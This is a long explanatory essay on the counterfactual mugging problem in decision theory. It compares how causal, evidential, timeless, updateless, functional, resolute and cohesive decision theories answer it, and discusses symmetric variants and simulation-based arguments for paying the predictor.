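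The payer will reply that people have a vaccine before they know whether they will need it, whereas Nesov's predictor rewards you on heads only if you would pay on tails after learning that paying can't help you. A theory that recommended paying only to people who didn't yet know the result would win nothing. A theory with the highest average therefore has to recommend an apparently pointless act. Whether this makes the act rational depends on whether we should test theories or acts, and Greene's method doesn't settle that for someone who thinks rationality is about acts. Greene himself concludes that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary.

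Greene's version of the argument also doesn't apply to every predictor. If the predictor made its forecast before you were born, your theory couldn't have influenced it. Greene says that in such a case we would be testing whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. His success argument therefore gives you no reason to pay a predictor who made the forecast before you could have adopted any theory. A CDT agent rewriting itself would set nearly the same limit.

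Yudkowsky warned readers to be suspicious whenever they find themselves "defining the 'winner' as someone other than the agent" with the most money. After tails, the agent with the most money is the one who refuses to pay. Demski's post explains that Newcomb-like cases differ from Nesov's because reasoning from an earlier point of view can benefit the person who is choosing. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can work out the predictor's forecast before you choose. If you use that knowledge to take both boxes, the predictor will have foreseen it and left you only the thousand. If you ignore it and take one box, you get the million.

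In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, Demski observes that the gains go to other possible selves you no longer believe in, and that your initial probabilities determine whether there is any gain. One commenter thought the gains go to other possible selves in both problems. On this view, choosing differently in Agent Simulates Predictor means you were never in the situation you seemed to be in, whereas in counterfactual mugging you exist and the coin is tails whatever you do. Either way, unless you might be a simulation run by the predictor, you can't point to anyone who is better off because you paid. The next argument tries to remove this weakness.

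### A predictor who asks on both sides

Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it independently came up with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a version in which someone who would pay on either result always comes out ahead. The predictor tosses a coin and tells you the result. It asks you for $100 whichever way the coin landed. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted, before you decided, that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

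Since you may pay on one side and not the other, there are four policies.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the two people are you on heads and you on tails. Refusing on either side saves you $100, whatever you would have done on the other. But if you refuse on both sides you get nothing, when paying on both would have given you $9,900 for certain.

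In the symmetric game, the refuser can no longer use the favourite objection to paying in Nesov's game, that it loses money on the only side of the coin that is real. However the coin lands, a person who always refuses ends up worse off than a person who always pays. This comparison doesn't require averaging over outcomes that didn't happen.

Leong later revised the example in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, because the symmetry of the original had helped less in explaining it than he had hoped. In the new version, the predictor tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the game and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope and does you $1 million worth of damage if it predicted that you would have refused. You therefore lose $1 if you would pay whichever way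 the coin landed, and $1 million if you would refuse either way.

One unpersuaded reader thought the change from a prize to a threat mattered, because giving in to extortion encourages more of it. Leong answered that you should assume nobody will ever know and the predictor will never do this again. Another reader said he would refuse because his other self, on the side where the coin didn't land, doesn't exist and can't be punished. A third replied that the predictor would then have correctly predicted that he would refuse on that side and would punish him on this one. The rules support that reply, since the damage falls on the real person who refused and not only on an imaginary one.

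The more serious objection is that you can have an ordinary reason to pay in the symmetric game. You know that you reason in much the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails, as two copies of a person would in a green room and a blue one. Paying is therefore strong evidence that you would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way, and so that you will get the $10,000. An EDT agent can pay for this reason without caring about outcomes that didn't happen. In Nesov's game, paying gives you no such evidence, because the coin has already ruled out the prize. So you can consistently pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original.

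CDT agents can't use this reason, because paying doesn't cause the other payment or change a forecast the predictor has already made. They refuse on both sides and get nothing. The symmetric game does count against CDT, but in much the same way as Newcomb's problem already does, and CDT's defenders can give the same answer.

Defenders of the argument have proposed repairing it by making the two sides unequal. The predictor asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Being willing to pay $100 doesn't guarantee that you would pay $200, so you can no longer simply infer one choice from the other. Paying on both sides still guarantees a gain of $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails, and refusing on both still brings nothing. If the repair works, you can secure the gain only by choosing a policy for both sides together.

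Making the sums unequal probably doesn't work completely. The difference between $100 and $200 is small compared with a $10,000 prize, and most reasons for paying $100 are also reasons for paying $200, so your choice on one side would remain good evidence about the other. You could weaken that evidence by making the sums more unequal or the situations less alike. But as the link weakens, each side becomes more like a separate game in which you pay only for the sake of someone on the other side. Someone who refuses to do that in Nesov's game has no new reason to do it here. The refuser would still have to accept doing worse than the payer however the coin lands, as two strangers do when they betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

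In the table of four policies, paying only on tails has the same payoffs as paying in Nesov's game, −$100 on tails and +$10,000 on heads, and paying only on heads reverses these payoffs. The symmetric game is therefore two counterfactual muggings played on one coin, and the gain is certain because the gain from each covers the loss from the other. So the argument works against people who say that what would have happened on the other side can never matter to them, but not against those who will pay whenever paying goes with a gain on the side where they find themselves.

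A payer could get the same protection in Nesov's game by betting on the coin. Suppose you know about the game before the toss and bet $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads you collect $10,000 from the predictor and lose the bet, and on tails you win the bet and hand over $100, so you finish with $4,950 either way. A refuser can't guarantee a gain like this, because without the predictor's prize, an even-odds bet loses as much on one side of the coin as it wins on the other. But you have to place the bet before the toss, and the person in Nesov's story hears of the game only after tails, so they have no winnings to offset the $100.

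## Which decision theories pay, and how do they reach their answers?

You should be able to settle this dispute by using a decision theory to calculate the values of paying and refusing, then taking the option with the higher value. In Nesov's game, your winnings depend on the coin toss and the predictor's forecast, which are both in the past by the time you choose. There are therefore four situations to consider.

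| Coin | Forecast of what you would do on tails | If you would pay | If you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | You pay | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Heads | You refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Tails | You pay | −$100 | $0 |
| Tails | You refuse | −$100 | $0 |

A perfect predictor never forecasts wrongly, but the table includes wrong forecasts because some theories have you consider them anyway. Followers of every theory can accept the table's figures, but they disagree about how probable each row is when you compare paying with refusing. Some ignore the heads rows once they know the coin fell tails, and some hold the forecast fixed when they imagine choosing differently.

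### Causal and evidential decision theory

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write CDT and EDT in a common form. Take everything that your act can't influence, and let K stand for one complete way those things might be. Their formulas also cover an act's uncertain effects, but paying the predictor has none, so here they reduce to:

- CDT: value of an act = the sum, over every K, of Pr(K) × the value of doing the act in K
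- EDT: value of an act = the sum, over every K, of Pr(K given the act) × the value of doing the act in K

Each row of the table is one K. After tails, the heads rows have probability 0. Let *f* be the probability that the predictor forecast payment. A CDT agent uses the same *f* for both options, because neither option can change a forecast that already exists:

- paying: *f* × (−$100) + (1 − *f*) × (−$100) = −$100
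- refusing: *f* × $0 + (1 − *f*) × $0 = $0

The value of *f* makes no difference to a CDT agent, which refuses however good the predictor is. Casper (2020) gets the same result in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, using a version with stakes of $1 and $10, where being a payer is worth $4.50 on average before the toss. He counts this as a failure of CDT because he judges a theory by whether someone who wanted the best results would commit to it in advance. Many causal decision theorists would reject that test. A CDT agent would have a reason to pay only if it doubted that the coin really fell tails, for example because it suspected it was a simulation.

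An EDT agent lets the forecast vary with the choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Paying is then strong evidence that the predictor forecast payment, and refusing is strong evidence that it didn't:

- paying: 0.99 × (−$100) + 0.01 × (−$100) = −$100
- refusing: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $0 = $0

In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box because that is strong evidence that the box contains a million dollars. In Nesov's game, paying is equally strong evidence of a favourable forecast, but such a forecast earns the agent nothing once the coin has landed tails.

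EDT agents do pay some predictors. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may then send her a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. The predictor explains this rule in the letter.

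In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether she has termites. The homeowner doesn't know whether she has termites when the letter arrives, so paying can be evidence that she doesn't. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the agent already knows the coin landed tails when she is asked to pay, so paying can't give her similar evidence about the coin.

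An EDT agent who disregarded the news of tails could reach a different answer. With heads and tails still equally likely, learning that you are someone who would pay if asked is excellent news:

- would pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × 0.99 × $10,000 = $4,900
- would refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50

An EDT agent who ignores the coin's result will pay only if it compares policies. If it compares acts, it will refuse, because it hands over $100 only when the coin falls tails. Learning that it pays would therefore be bad news, and it values paying at −$100.

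### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) for problems in which someone has predicted your choice. A TDT agent treats its choice as setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's model. The forecast therefore changes with the choice, as it does for an EDT agent, but in TDT this is because the same procedure produces both the forecast and the choice.

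Yudkowsky wrote in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009) that his theory could handle Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in a desert, and a driver who is expert at reading faces will rescue you only if you are really going to pay him $100 in town. Yudkowsky listed Nesov's game, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, among the problems he couldn't solve.

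He still thought a reflectively consistent agent would pay. But he had no general theory that recommended paying, because by the time the predictor asks for the money, you know you won't get the million.

You can draw the game as a diagram with arrows from the coin and from your decision procedure to your winnings. Before the toss, the procedure that pays is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and the one that refuses is worth nothing. Once you learn that the coin fell tails, you set it to tails in the diagram before choosing. Your procedure still determines the forecast, but the forecast no longer affects your winnings, so paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is still worth nothing.

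A TDT agent refuses because it updates on the coin landing tails before it applies the theory. You could make it pay by drawing a different diagram, in which the agent still cares about the heads world after seeing tails. But drawing that diagram presupposes that the heads world should count, which is what the refuser disputes.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would have him decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, and then carry out that decision even though he did know. He could easily describe this informally, but he couldn't turn it into a general algorithm.

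### Wei Dai's program

Wei Dai proposed such an algorithm in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced what became updateless decision theory (UDT). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm knows its own source code, S, and has a record, X, of all its memories and everything it has sensed. It has to decide which output S should produce when its input is X.

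Dai treats the universe as a program that runs the agent's decision procedure, S, somewhere inside it. Choosing what S returns for input X determines how the universe program continues wherever it runs S on X. The choice also matters wherever the universe runs something that gives the same output as S, such as an accurate model in a predictor's head. The agent may not know which program is its universe, so it has preferences about how a list of programs should run. In the simplest case, it assigns a probability to each program and a utility to each way that program could run.

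Dai writes Nesov's game as a short program in the language Python. With shorter names, and with heads and tails exchanged so that tails is the side on which you pay, it looks like this:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "pay":
            balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if Predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
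```

The first line defines a universe, P, whose input is the result of the toss. The second line gives you $100 to start with. If the coin falls tails, the next three lines run S, your decision algorithm, with the input "tails", and take the $100 away if S returns "pay".

The last three lines cover heads, where P runs the predictor instead of running S directly. The predictor examines S and works out what S would have returned for the input "tails". If the answer is "pay", you receive $10,000.

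Dai then has the AI maximise 0.5 × (balance after tails) + 0.5 × (balance after heads). With a perfect predictor, the two possible answers to "tails" compare as follows:

| S("tails") returns | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pay" | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| "refuse" | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, so S returns "pay". Dai doesn't require the predictor to be perfect. With these sums, S returns "pay" as long as doing so raises the probability of a forecast of payment by more than one percentage point.

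The input "tails" determines which answer S has to give, but S still includes the heads run in its calculation. Choosing an answer to "tails" also differs from choosing to hand over money. You hand over money only if the coin lands tails, but the fact that S returns "pay" for the input "tails" holds whichever way the coin lands. Someone who chooses that answer can therefore count its effect on heads, which an EDT agent comparing acts could not.

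Dai shows that a rule that never updates need not fail in everyday life, even though ignoring evidence there usually leads to bad decisions. If a program never runs S on the input S has received, and nothing else in that program depends on S's answer, then the program adds the same amount to the value of every option. S can therefore leave that program out, which has the same effect as giving it probability 0.

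One of Dai's examples is an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, S outputs a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to output the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, S begins at 1/2, moves to 3/8 after two red balls, and reaches 0 once all the red balls are gone.

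Someone who updated after every draw would make the same predictions. S makes them without updating, like the doctor who plans a treatment for each test result, because its score after two red balls depends only on what it predicts after two red balls.

Dai's program gave Yudkowsky the kind of explicit rule he had been looking for, but it does not give a refuser a new reason to pay. The weights of 0.5 are part of what the agent cares about, and it never revises them. Someone who cares only about the world that turns out to be real will say that S should stop caring about the heads run when it receives the input "tails".

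The program also relies on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates how likely the predictor's code is to return "pay" if S does. He regarded uncertainty about mathematical facts as an open problem, and such uncertainty causes trouble for updateless agents when a mathematical fact takes the place of the coin flip.

### Choosing a whole policy

In 2009, Dai's algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received. In February 2010, he fixed what he regarded as a bug by making the algorithm choose a complete policy, with an output for every possible input, and then follow that policy for the input it had received. A comment under his original post had already suggested a similar approach, in which an AI looks up its current input in the table of answers its creator would write with unlimited time.

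The bug affects agents that have to coordinate with copies of themselves. Suppose someone copies you and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. If copy 1 considers only what to do with the input "1", A is better if copy 2 chooses B, and B is better if copy 2 chooses A. Copy 2 has the same problem. If both solve it by choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet, they both choose A and get nothing.

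When each copy chooses a whole policy, two of the four possible policies win: "1 chooses A and 2 chooses B", and the reverse. Because the copies search in the same way, they both settle on the same winning policy, here the first. Each copy then follows its own part, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

Nesov's game has only one input that calls for a choice, so both versions of UDT give the same answer there. A UDT agent pays because choosing "pay" for the input "tails" is worth $4,950 more than choosing "refuse", averaged over both sides of the coin.

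Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make a more general argument for choosing policies. They imagine an AI that has grown rich by trading shares, and a researcher who can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the AI can stop it only by sending him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay.

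Once the researcher has released the virus, a CDT agent compares losing $100 million by paying with losing $150 million by refusing, and it pays. The researcher knows this, so he releases the virus. An agent that compares policies reasons that if its policy is to refuse, the researcher will never release the virus and the agent will lose nothing, so it adopts that policy.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this advantage is general. An agent that chooses policies can always act like one that updates, because "do whatever looks best after each observation" is itself a policy. So, judged before any observation, choosing policies never does worse than updating, and it does better when the best policy requires an action that an updating agent would reject.

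That is true, but the last sentence of the argument depends on judging agents before they have observed anything, and refusers reject that standpoint. The blackmail example also makes the conclusion look better supported than it is. An agent whose policy is to refuse the researcher never meets him, so it ends up richer in the actual world, but in Nesov's game the coin alone decides whether you face the demand. A refuser could accept policy selection only where the policy affects what you will observe.

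Soares and Fallenstein also show that choosing policies isn't enough. In their second version of the story, the researcher bases his prediction on a copy of the AI's original source code. The AI knows about him and could still change itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal agent that compares policies now has no reason to adopt the policy of refusing, because nothing it does can influence what he finds in the old code.

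The same problem arises in Nesov's game if the forecast already exists. Even if you ignore the news of tails and compare policies, counting only causal effects then makes the expected value of paying $50 lower than that of refusing. To conclude that you should pay, you also have to treat the forecast as changing with your policy, because the predictor is modelling the same algorithm that you are running. Soares and Fallenstein present UDT as the combination of these two ideas.

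### Functional decision theory

In functional decision theory (FDT), you ask which output of your own decision function would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss Nesov's game in their 2017 paper, so its verdict has to come from their formula and from the examples closest to it. In slightly simplified notation, they define CDT and FDT like this:

- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
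- FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

E(V | …) is the expected value given whatever follows the bar. The instruction do(…) means to set something to a particular value and work out what else changes as a result. P is the agent's probabilities, G is a diagram of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed.

The formulas differ in two ways. A CDT agent sets its physical act, while an FDT agent sets the output of its decision function, so anything that depends on that function changes too, including an accurate forecast. A CDT agent also conditions on the observation *x*. In the FDT formula, *x* is only an input to the function, so observing *x* changes which output the agent is choosing but not the probabilities.

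In this formula, the agent chooses an act for the observation it has made. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. It would matter in the case of the two numbered copies, but it doesn't in Nesov's game, where you have only one choice to make.

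In Nesov's game, setting the function's output for "tails" to "pay" makes the forecast "pays" but leaves heads and tails equally likely, because the coin doesn't depend on your decision function. The formula then gives an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Setting the output to "refuse" gives $0, so an FDT agent pays.

This calculation assumes that P contains the probabilities you had before you learned that the coin landed tails. If you updated P first and then applied the formula, you would get −$100 for paying and refuse, as a TDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent's model of the world loosely enough to allow that reading, but their worked examples don't.

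In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, the agent can see the million, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent doesn't treat the full box as certain when she calculates her expected payoffs. If her function takes one box on seeing the million, she expects about $990,000, because the box will almost always be full. If it takes both, she expects only about $11,000. She therefore takes only the million, even though she could take the extra $1,000 too.

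A blackmail example is even closer to Nesov's game. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only after predicting that she will pay. If there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment, an agent who always pays loses $1,000, and an agent who always refuses loses an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an FDT agent refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

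Her policy didn't cause that mistake and can't undo it, just as a payer's policy can't change how Nesov's coin landed. The agent knows she is in the rare situation where her policy loses, and she follows it even though this costs her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. It would be very odd for someone who accepted this to refuse to pay Nesov's predictor $100, so FDT almost certainly recommends paying.

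Critics may instead take the blackmail case as a reason to reject FDT. They can also object to its formula. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out the probabilities of outcomes when you suppose that your decision function has a different output. If the function in fact returns "pay", supposing that it returns "refuse" is like supposing that a sum has a different answer.

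Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is a serious gap, and they call working out what depends on your decision function perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The gap matters little in Nesov's game, because the setup specifies how the predictor responds to each answer. Schwarz suggests the agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a given choice. This is an ordinary supposition about the world, and it leads to the same $4,950, provided the agent still uses the earlier probabilities.

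A 2025 defence of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, gives a different argument for paying, based on a thought experiment. You wake up in one of two identical white rooms, depending on a coin toss you can't remember. You may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin fell heads and a $100 fine if it fell tails. Since you don't know which room you are in, taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so you should take it.

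The post claims that Nesov's game is the same problem if the predictor forecasts your choice by simulating you. On heads, the simulated you hears the same announcement of tails that the real you hears on tails. So when you hear it, the probability of tails is still 1/2. On this account, payers don't know how the coin landed, so they aren't ignoring the result when they pay.

This argument applies only to predictors that work by simulation, and an FDT agent doesn't need it. The formula gives $4,950 even if you are certain that you are real and that the coin fell tails. In the comments, one reader asked about a predictor that carefully analyses your brain instead of simulating you, and another said that FDT doesn't in general require you to consider whether you are in a simulation. The argument does give you a separate reason to pay predictors that simulate you, and even people who always update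 might accept that reason.

### Resolute and cohesive choice

McClennen's resolute chooser pays if she resolved to do so before the toss, but in Nesov's original story she made no such resolution. If she plans after tails, she compares −$100 with $0 and decides to refuse. She would pay only if a broader resolution covered the game, such as a promise to honour every bet she would have accepted in advance.

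Meacham's cohesive decision theory needs only a hypothetical commitment. Isaacs and Levinstein place that commitment roughly at the start of your life, before anyone had made any predictions. They point out that the theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so fits a hypothetical earlier plan, not because it is good news.

At the start of your life, meeting Nesov's predictor would have seemed extremely unlikely. If the chance of ever meeting it was *p*, a plan to pay was worth *p* × $4,950 and a plan to refuse was worth nothing. Even if *p* was one in a trillion, paying was the better plan, as long as you didn't think you were about as likely to meet someone like No-mega, who rewards people for refusing. A cohesive chooser therefore pays.

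Binding yourself before the predictor examined you would have caused a favourable forecast in the ordinary way, so this rule doesn't require you to suppose that your decision function has a different output. The rule is harder to apply to a predictor that made its forecast before you were born, since you couldn't have bound yourself early enough. FDT and UDT agents don't face this difficulty, because they count the forecast as depending on their decision function no matter when the predictor made it.

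The following table gives each theory's verdict on Nesov's original story, with a perfect predictor, after you have learned that the coin fell tails.

| Theory | Verdict | Value of paying, compared with $0 for refusing | Step that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | −$100 | You update on tails, and paying has no good effects |
| EDT | Refuse | −$100 | You update on tails, and a favourable forecast is then worth nothing |
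| EDT without updating, comparing policies | Pay | +$4,950 | Being a payer is good news about what happens on heads |
| TDT | Refuse | −$100 | Your choice determines the forecast, but you have already updated on tails |
| UDT, 2009 version | Pay | +$4,950 | You choose an output for the input "tails" and count its results on both sides of the coin |
| UDT, 2010 version | Pay | +$4,950 | You choose a whole policy and count its results on both sides of the coin |
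| FDT | Pay | +$4,950 | The forecast depends on your decision function, and tails changes only which output you choose |
| Resolute choice | Refuse, unless an earlier resolution covers the case | −$100 | You had no chance to resolve to pay |
| Cohesive decision theory | Pay | +$4,950, times the initial chance of meeting the predictor | You follow the plan you would have wanted to bind yourself to at the start |

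## Does it matter that you might be a simulation run by the predictor?

A CDT agent refuses to pay because it assumes it is the real person the coin went against. But if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating you and telling the simulation that the coin fell tails, you can't know whether you are the real person or the simulation. Paying loses you $100 if you are the real person, but it gets the real person $10,000 if you are the simulation, so even a CDT agent may have a reason to pay.

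The argument is older than Nesov's game. The statistician Radford Neal applied it to Newcomb's problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He argued that an extremely accurate predictor would have to measure your brain in detail and simulate your thinking on a very powerful computer. If you accept functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious, and you couldn't know that you weren't it. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* used the same reasoning and decided to pay.

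### One simulation

Suppose the predictor simulates you only if the coin lands heads, since it doesn't need a forecast on tails. Then exactly one version of you hears the request whichever way the coin lands, so your credence (degree of belief) that you are the simulation should be 1/2.

- If you are real, paying loses $100.
- If you are the simulation, paying causes the predictor to give the real you $10,000.

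Paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. A CDT agent therefore pays if the simulated agent cares about the real one's money.

The credence is easy to get wrong because, if you might be a simulation, "the coin fell tails" and "you hear that the coin fell tails" are different events. One of Nesov's readers suspected a mistake in their own calculation because it gave a probability of 2, and probabilities can't exceed 1.

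The predictor might instead run the simulation before the toss. Then you could be the simulation before a toss that lands heads, the simulation before a toss that lands tails, or the real you after tails. If you give each a credence of 1/3, paying wins $10,000 in the first case, does nothing in the second and costs $100 in the third. The average gain is $3,300, so you still pay.

Someone who refuses to pay can object that Nesov's predictor is completely honest. If the coin lands heads, the predictor tells the simulated you that it landed tails, which is false. If deceiving a simulated person counts as lying, an honest predictor can't make its forecast this way, so anyone who hears "tails" can conclude that they are real. Someone who pays can answer that the predictor owes honesty only to the real you. But then you can't be sure the coin landed tails just because the predictor says so, and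 Nesov's story was supposed to be about someone who knows that it did.

### Two simulations and a price of $101

The simple version of the argument can recommend a bad bet, as a LessWrong commenter showed. The predictor asks for $101 on tails, and on heads gives you only $100 if you would have paid. Before the toss, being a payer is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50, so you should want to be a refuser. Now suppose that on heads the predictor runs two simulations of you. Three versions of you might be hearing the request, and two of them are simulations. If your credence in being simulated is 2/3, the sum seems to be

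2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = +$33.

You would pay, and if you played many times the predictor would slowly take all your money.

The sum counts the $100 prize twice, once for each of the two simulated payments on heads. The person the commenter was arguing with accepted this, and replied that two simulations can't each have the power to win the money alone.

The value of a simulated payment depends on how the predictor uses the two answers. Suppose it picks one at random and acts on it. If you are a simulation, your payment then matters only half the time. Paying is therefore worth 2/3 × 1/2 × $100 − 1/3 × $101, or about −$0.33, so you correctly refuse.

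Suppose instead that the predictor gives the prize only if both simulations pay. If you expect the other simulation to pay, your payment makes the difference between $100 and nothing, so full credit is correct and paying is worth $33 to a CDT agent. If you expect the other simulation to refuse, paying wins nothing and is worth −$33.67. A CDT agent will therefore do whichever it expects itself to do.

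### When causal decision theory agrees with the advance plan

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, look for self-locating beliefs (beliefs about which of several possible observers you are) that make CDT agree with the policy that is best ex ante. Their main examples are Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma between twins. They don't discuss counterfactual mugging by name, but their framework covers any problem in which parts of the world depend on your policy, as Nesov's predictor does.

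The argument starts from a rule called Generalised Thirding, which says that your credence in being in a particular situation is the number of times you expect to be in it, divided by the total number of times you expect to be in any of the situations you might be in. In the $101 game, the expected number of simulated requests is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the expected number of real ones is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so your credence in being simulated is 1/1.5 = 2/3.

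The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin decides whether someone wakes once or twice, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Thirders think that on waking she should assign probability 1/3 to the result that wakes her once, and halfers say 1/2. By the thirders' rule, the credence of 2/3 in the $101 game was correct, and the mistake was in the credit.

Cooper and colleagues then have the CDT agent test a policy. The agent assumes that it follows the policy everywhere else and asks whether it would gain by acting differently only in the current situation. If it wouldn't, the policy is ratifiable. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that when a problem involves only exact copies of the agent, a CDT agent who uses Generalised Thirding can always ratify the policy that is best ex ante.

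This test gives the following results for the $101 game, where *p* is the probability that you pay when asked and each version of you randomises separately.

| The predictor gives the prize if | Chance of the prize on heads | Best policy ex ante | Policies a CDT agent can ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation picked at random pays | *p* | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both simulations pay | *p*² | Refuse | Refuse, pay, or pay with probability 50.5% |
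| At least one simulation pays | 2*p* − *p*² | Pay with probability 49.5% | Pay with probability 49.5% |

In the last row you do better by being unpredictable, because two simulations have two chances to win the prize and the real you has only one chance to lose $101. Neal similarly concludes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that in Newcomb's problem you may do best to choose at random if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

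The last column always includes the best policy ex ante, but it sometimes includes others too. The simulation argument therefore always allows a CDT agent to follow the best policy, but doesn't always require it. When both simulations have to pay, a CDT agent can also ratify paying every time, which loses 50 cents a game on average. With Nesov's original sums, it can ratify refusing even though paying is the better policy. If the predictor runs two simulations and gives $10,000 only if both pay, an agent who is sure that it will refuse can go on refusing, since the other simulation's refusal has already ruled out the prize. It would switch to paying if it thought the other simulation had more than a 0.5% chance of paying. With a single simulation, paying is the only policy a CDT agent can ratify.

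Cooper and colleagues also ask which predictors can be treated as though they ran simulations. The answer depends on how the chance of a favourable forecast varies with *p*. A finite number of simulations can reproduce that relationship exactly if it can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of paying and refusing, with no negative coefficients. All three rules in the table meet this condition. If the relationship is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as you like as their number grows, and some of the policies a CDT agent can ratify then approach the best one.

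Their last approach, Generalised Generalised Thirding, doesn't use simulations. It applies whenever the relationship has a definite slope everywhere (is differentiable). The agent gives some credence to being the predictor's forecast, and supposes that acting in that position shifts the forecast by some amount. These two quantities must balance, so the more credence the agent gives to being the forecast, the less influence it must suppose it has there.

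Take a predictor that is right 99% of the time and simulates nobody. One acceptable choice is a credence of 1/2 in being the forecast, where paying raises the chance of a favourable forecast from 1% to 99%. Paying is then worth

0.5 × 0.98 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,850.

An agent who expects to pay can also use a credence of 2/3 and an influence of 49 percentage points instead of 98, which makes paying worth about $3,233. The totals differ, but every acceptable choice of credence and influence leads to the same ratifiable policies, which always include the best policy ex ante. The $101 calculation was wrong because it raised the credence without reducing the influence.

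This method can't handle some predictors. A forecast might jump, for example if the predictor treated anyone less than certain to pay as a refuser. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions lets a CDT agent ratify the best policy.

These results show that a CDT agent can pay without contradicting itself. They are less useful for persuading someone who refuses to pay, because Cooper and colleagues looked for beliefs that justify the ex ante best policy, and the refuser doesn't accept that policy as the target. The beliefs are also hard to accept when there is no simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with anything that is bound to act as you do, as if it were an exact copy. But a predictor could write "pays" on a slip of paper that matches your choice perfectly, and few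 people would seriously wonder whether they were the slip.

### Predictors that don't simulate anyone

Neal accepts that the answer depends on how the predictor works. He argues that near-perfect prediction requires simulating people's thoughts, and that CDT then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A predictor could also do fairly well today by using statistical patterns, and he thinks you should take both boxes if it works that way.

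By the same reasoning, you would pay a predictor in Nesov's game that simulates you but refuse one that relies on a questionnaire. If the questionnaire is right 70% of the time, being a payer is still the better plan before the toss, by 0.5 × 0.4 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $1,950. So the simulation argument doesn't always support the plan that is better in advance. One LessWrong reader thought this was a serious defect, because the payoffs are the same however the predictor works. The argument's defender replied that different methods of prediction can reasonably call for different decisions. A CDT agent has to agree with the defender, since it cares about what its act causes.

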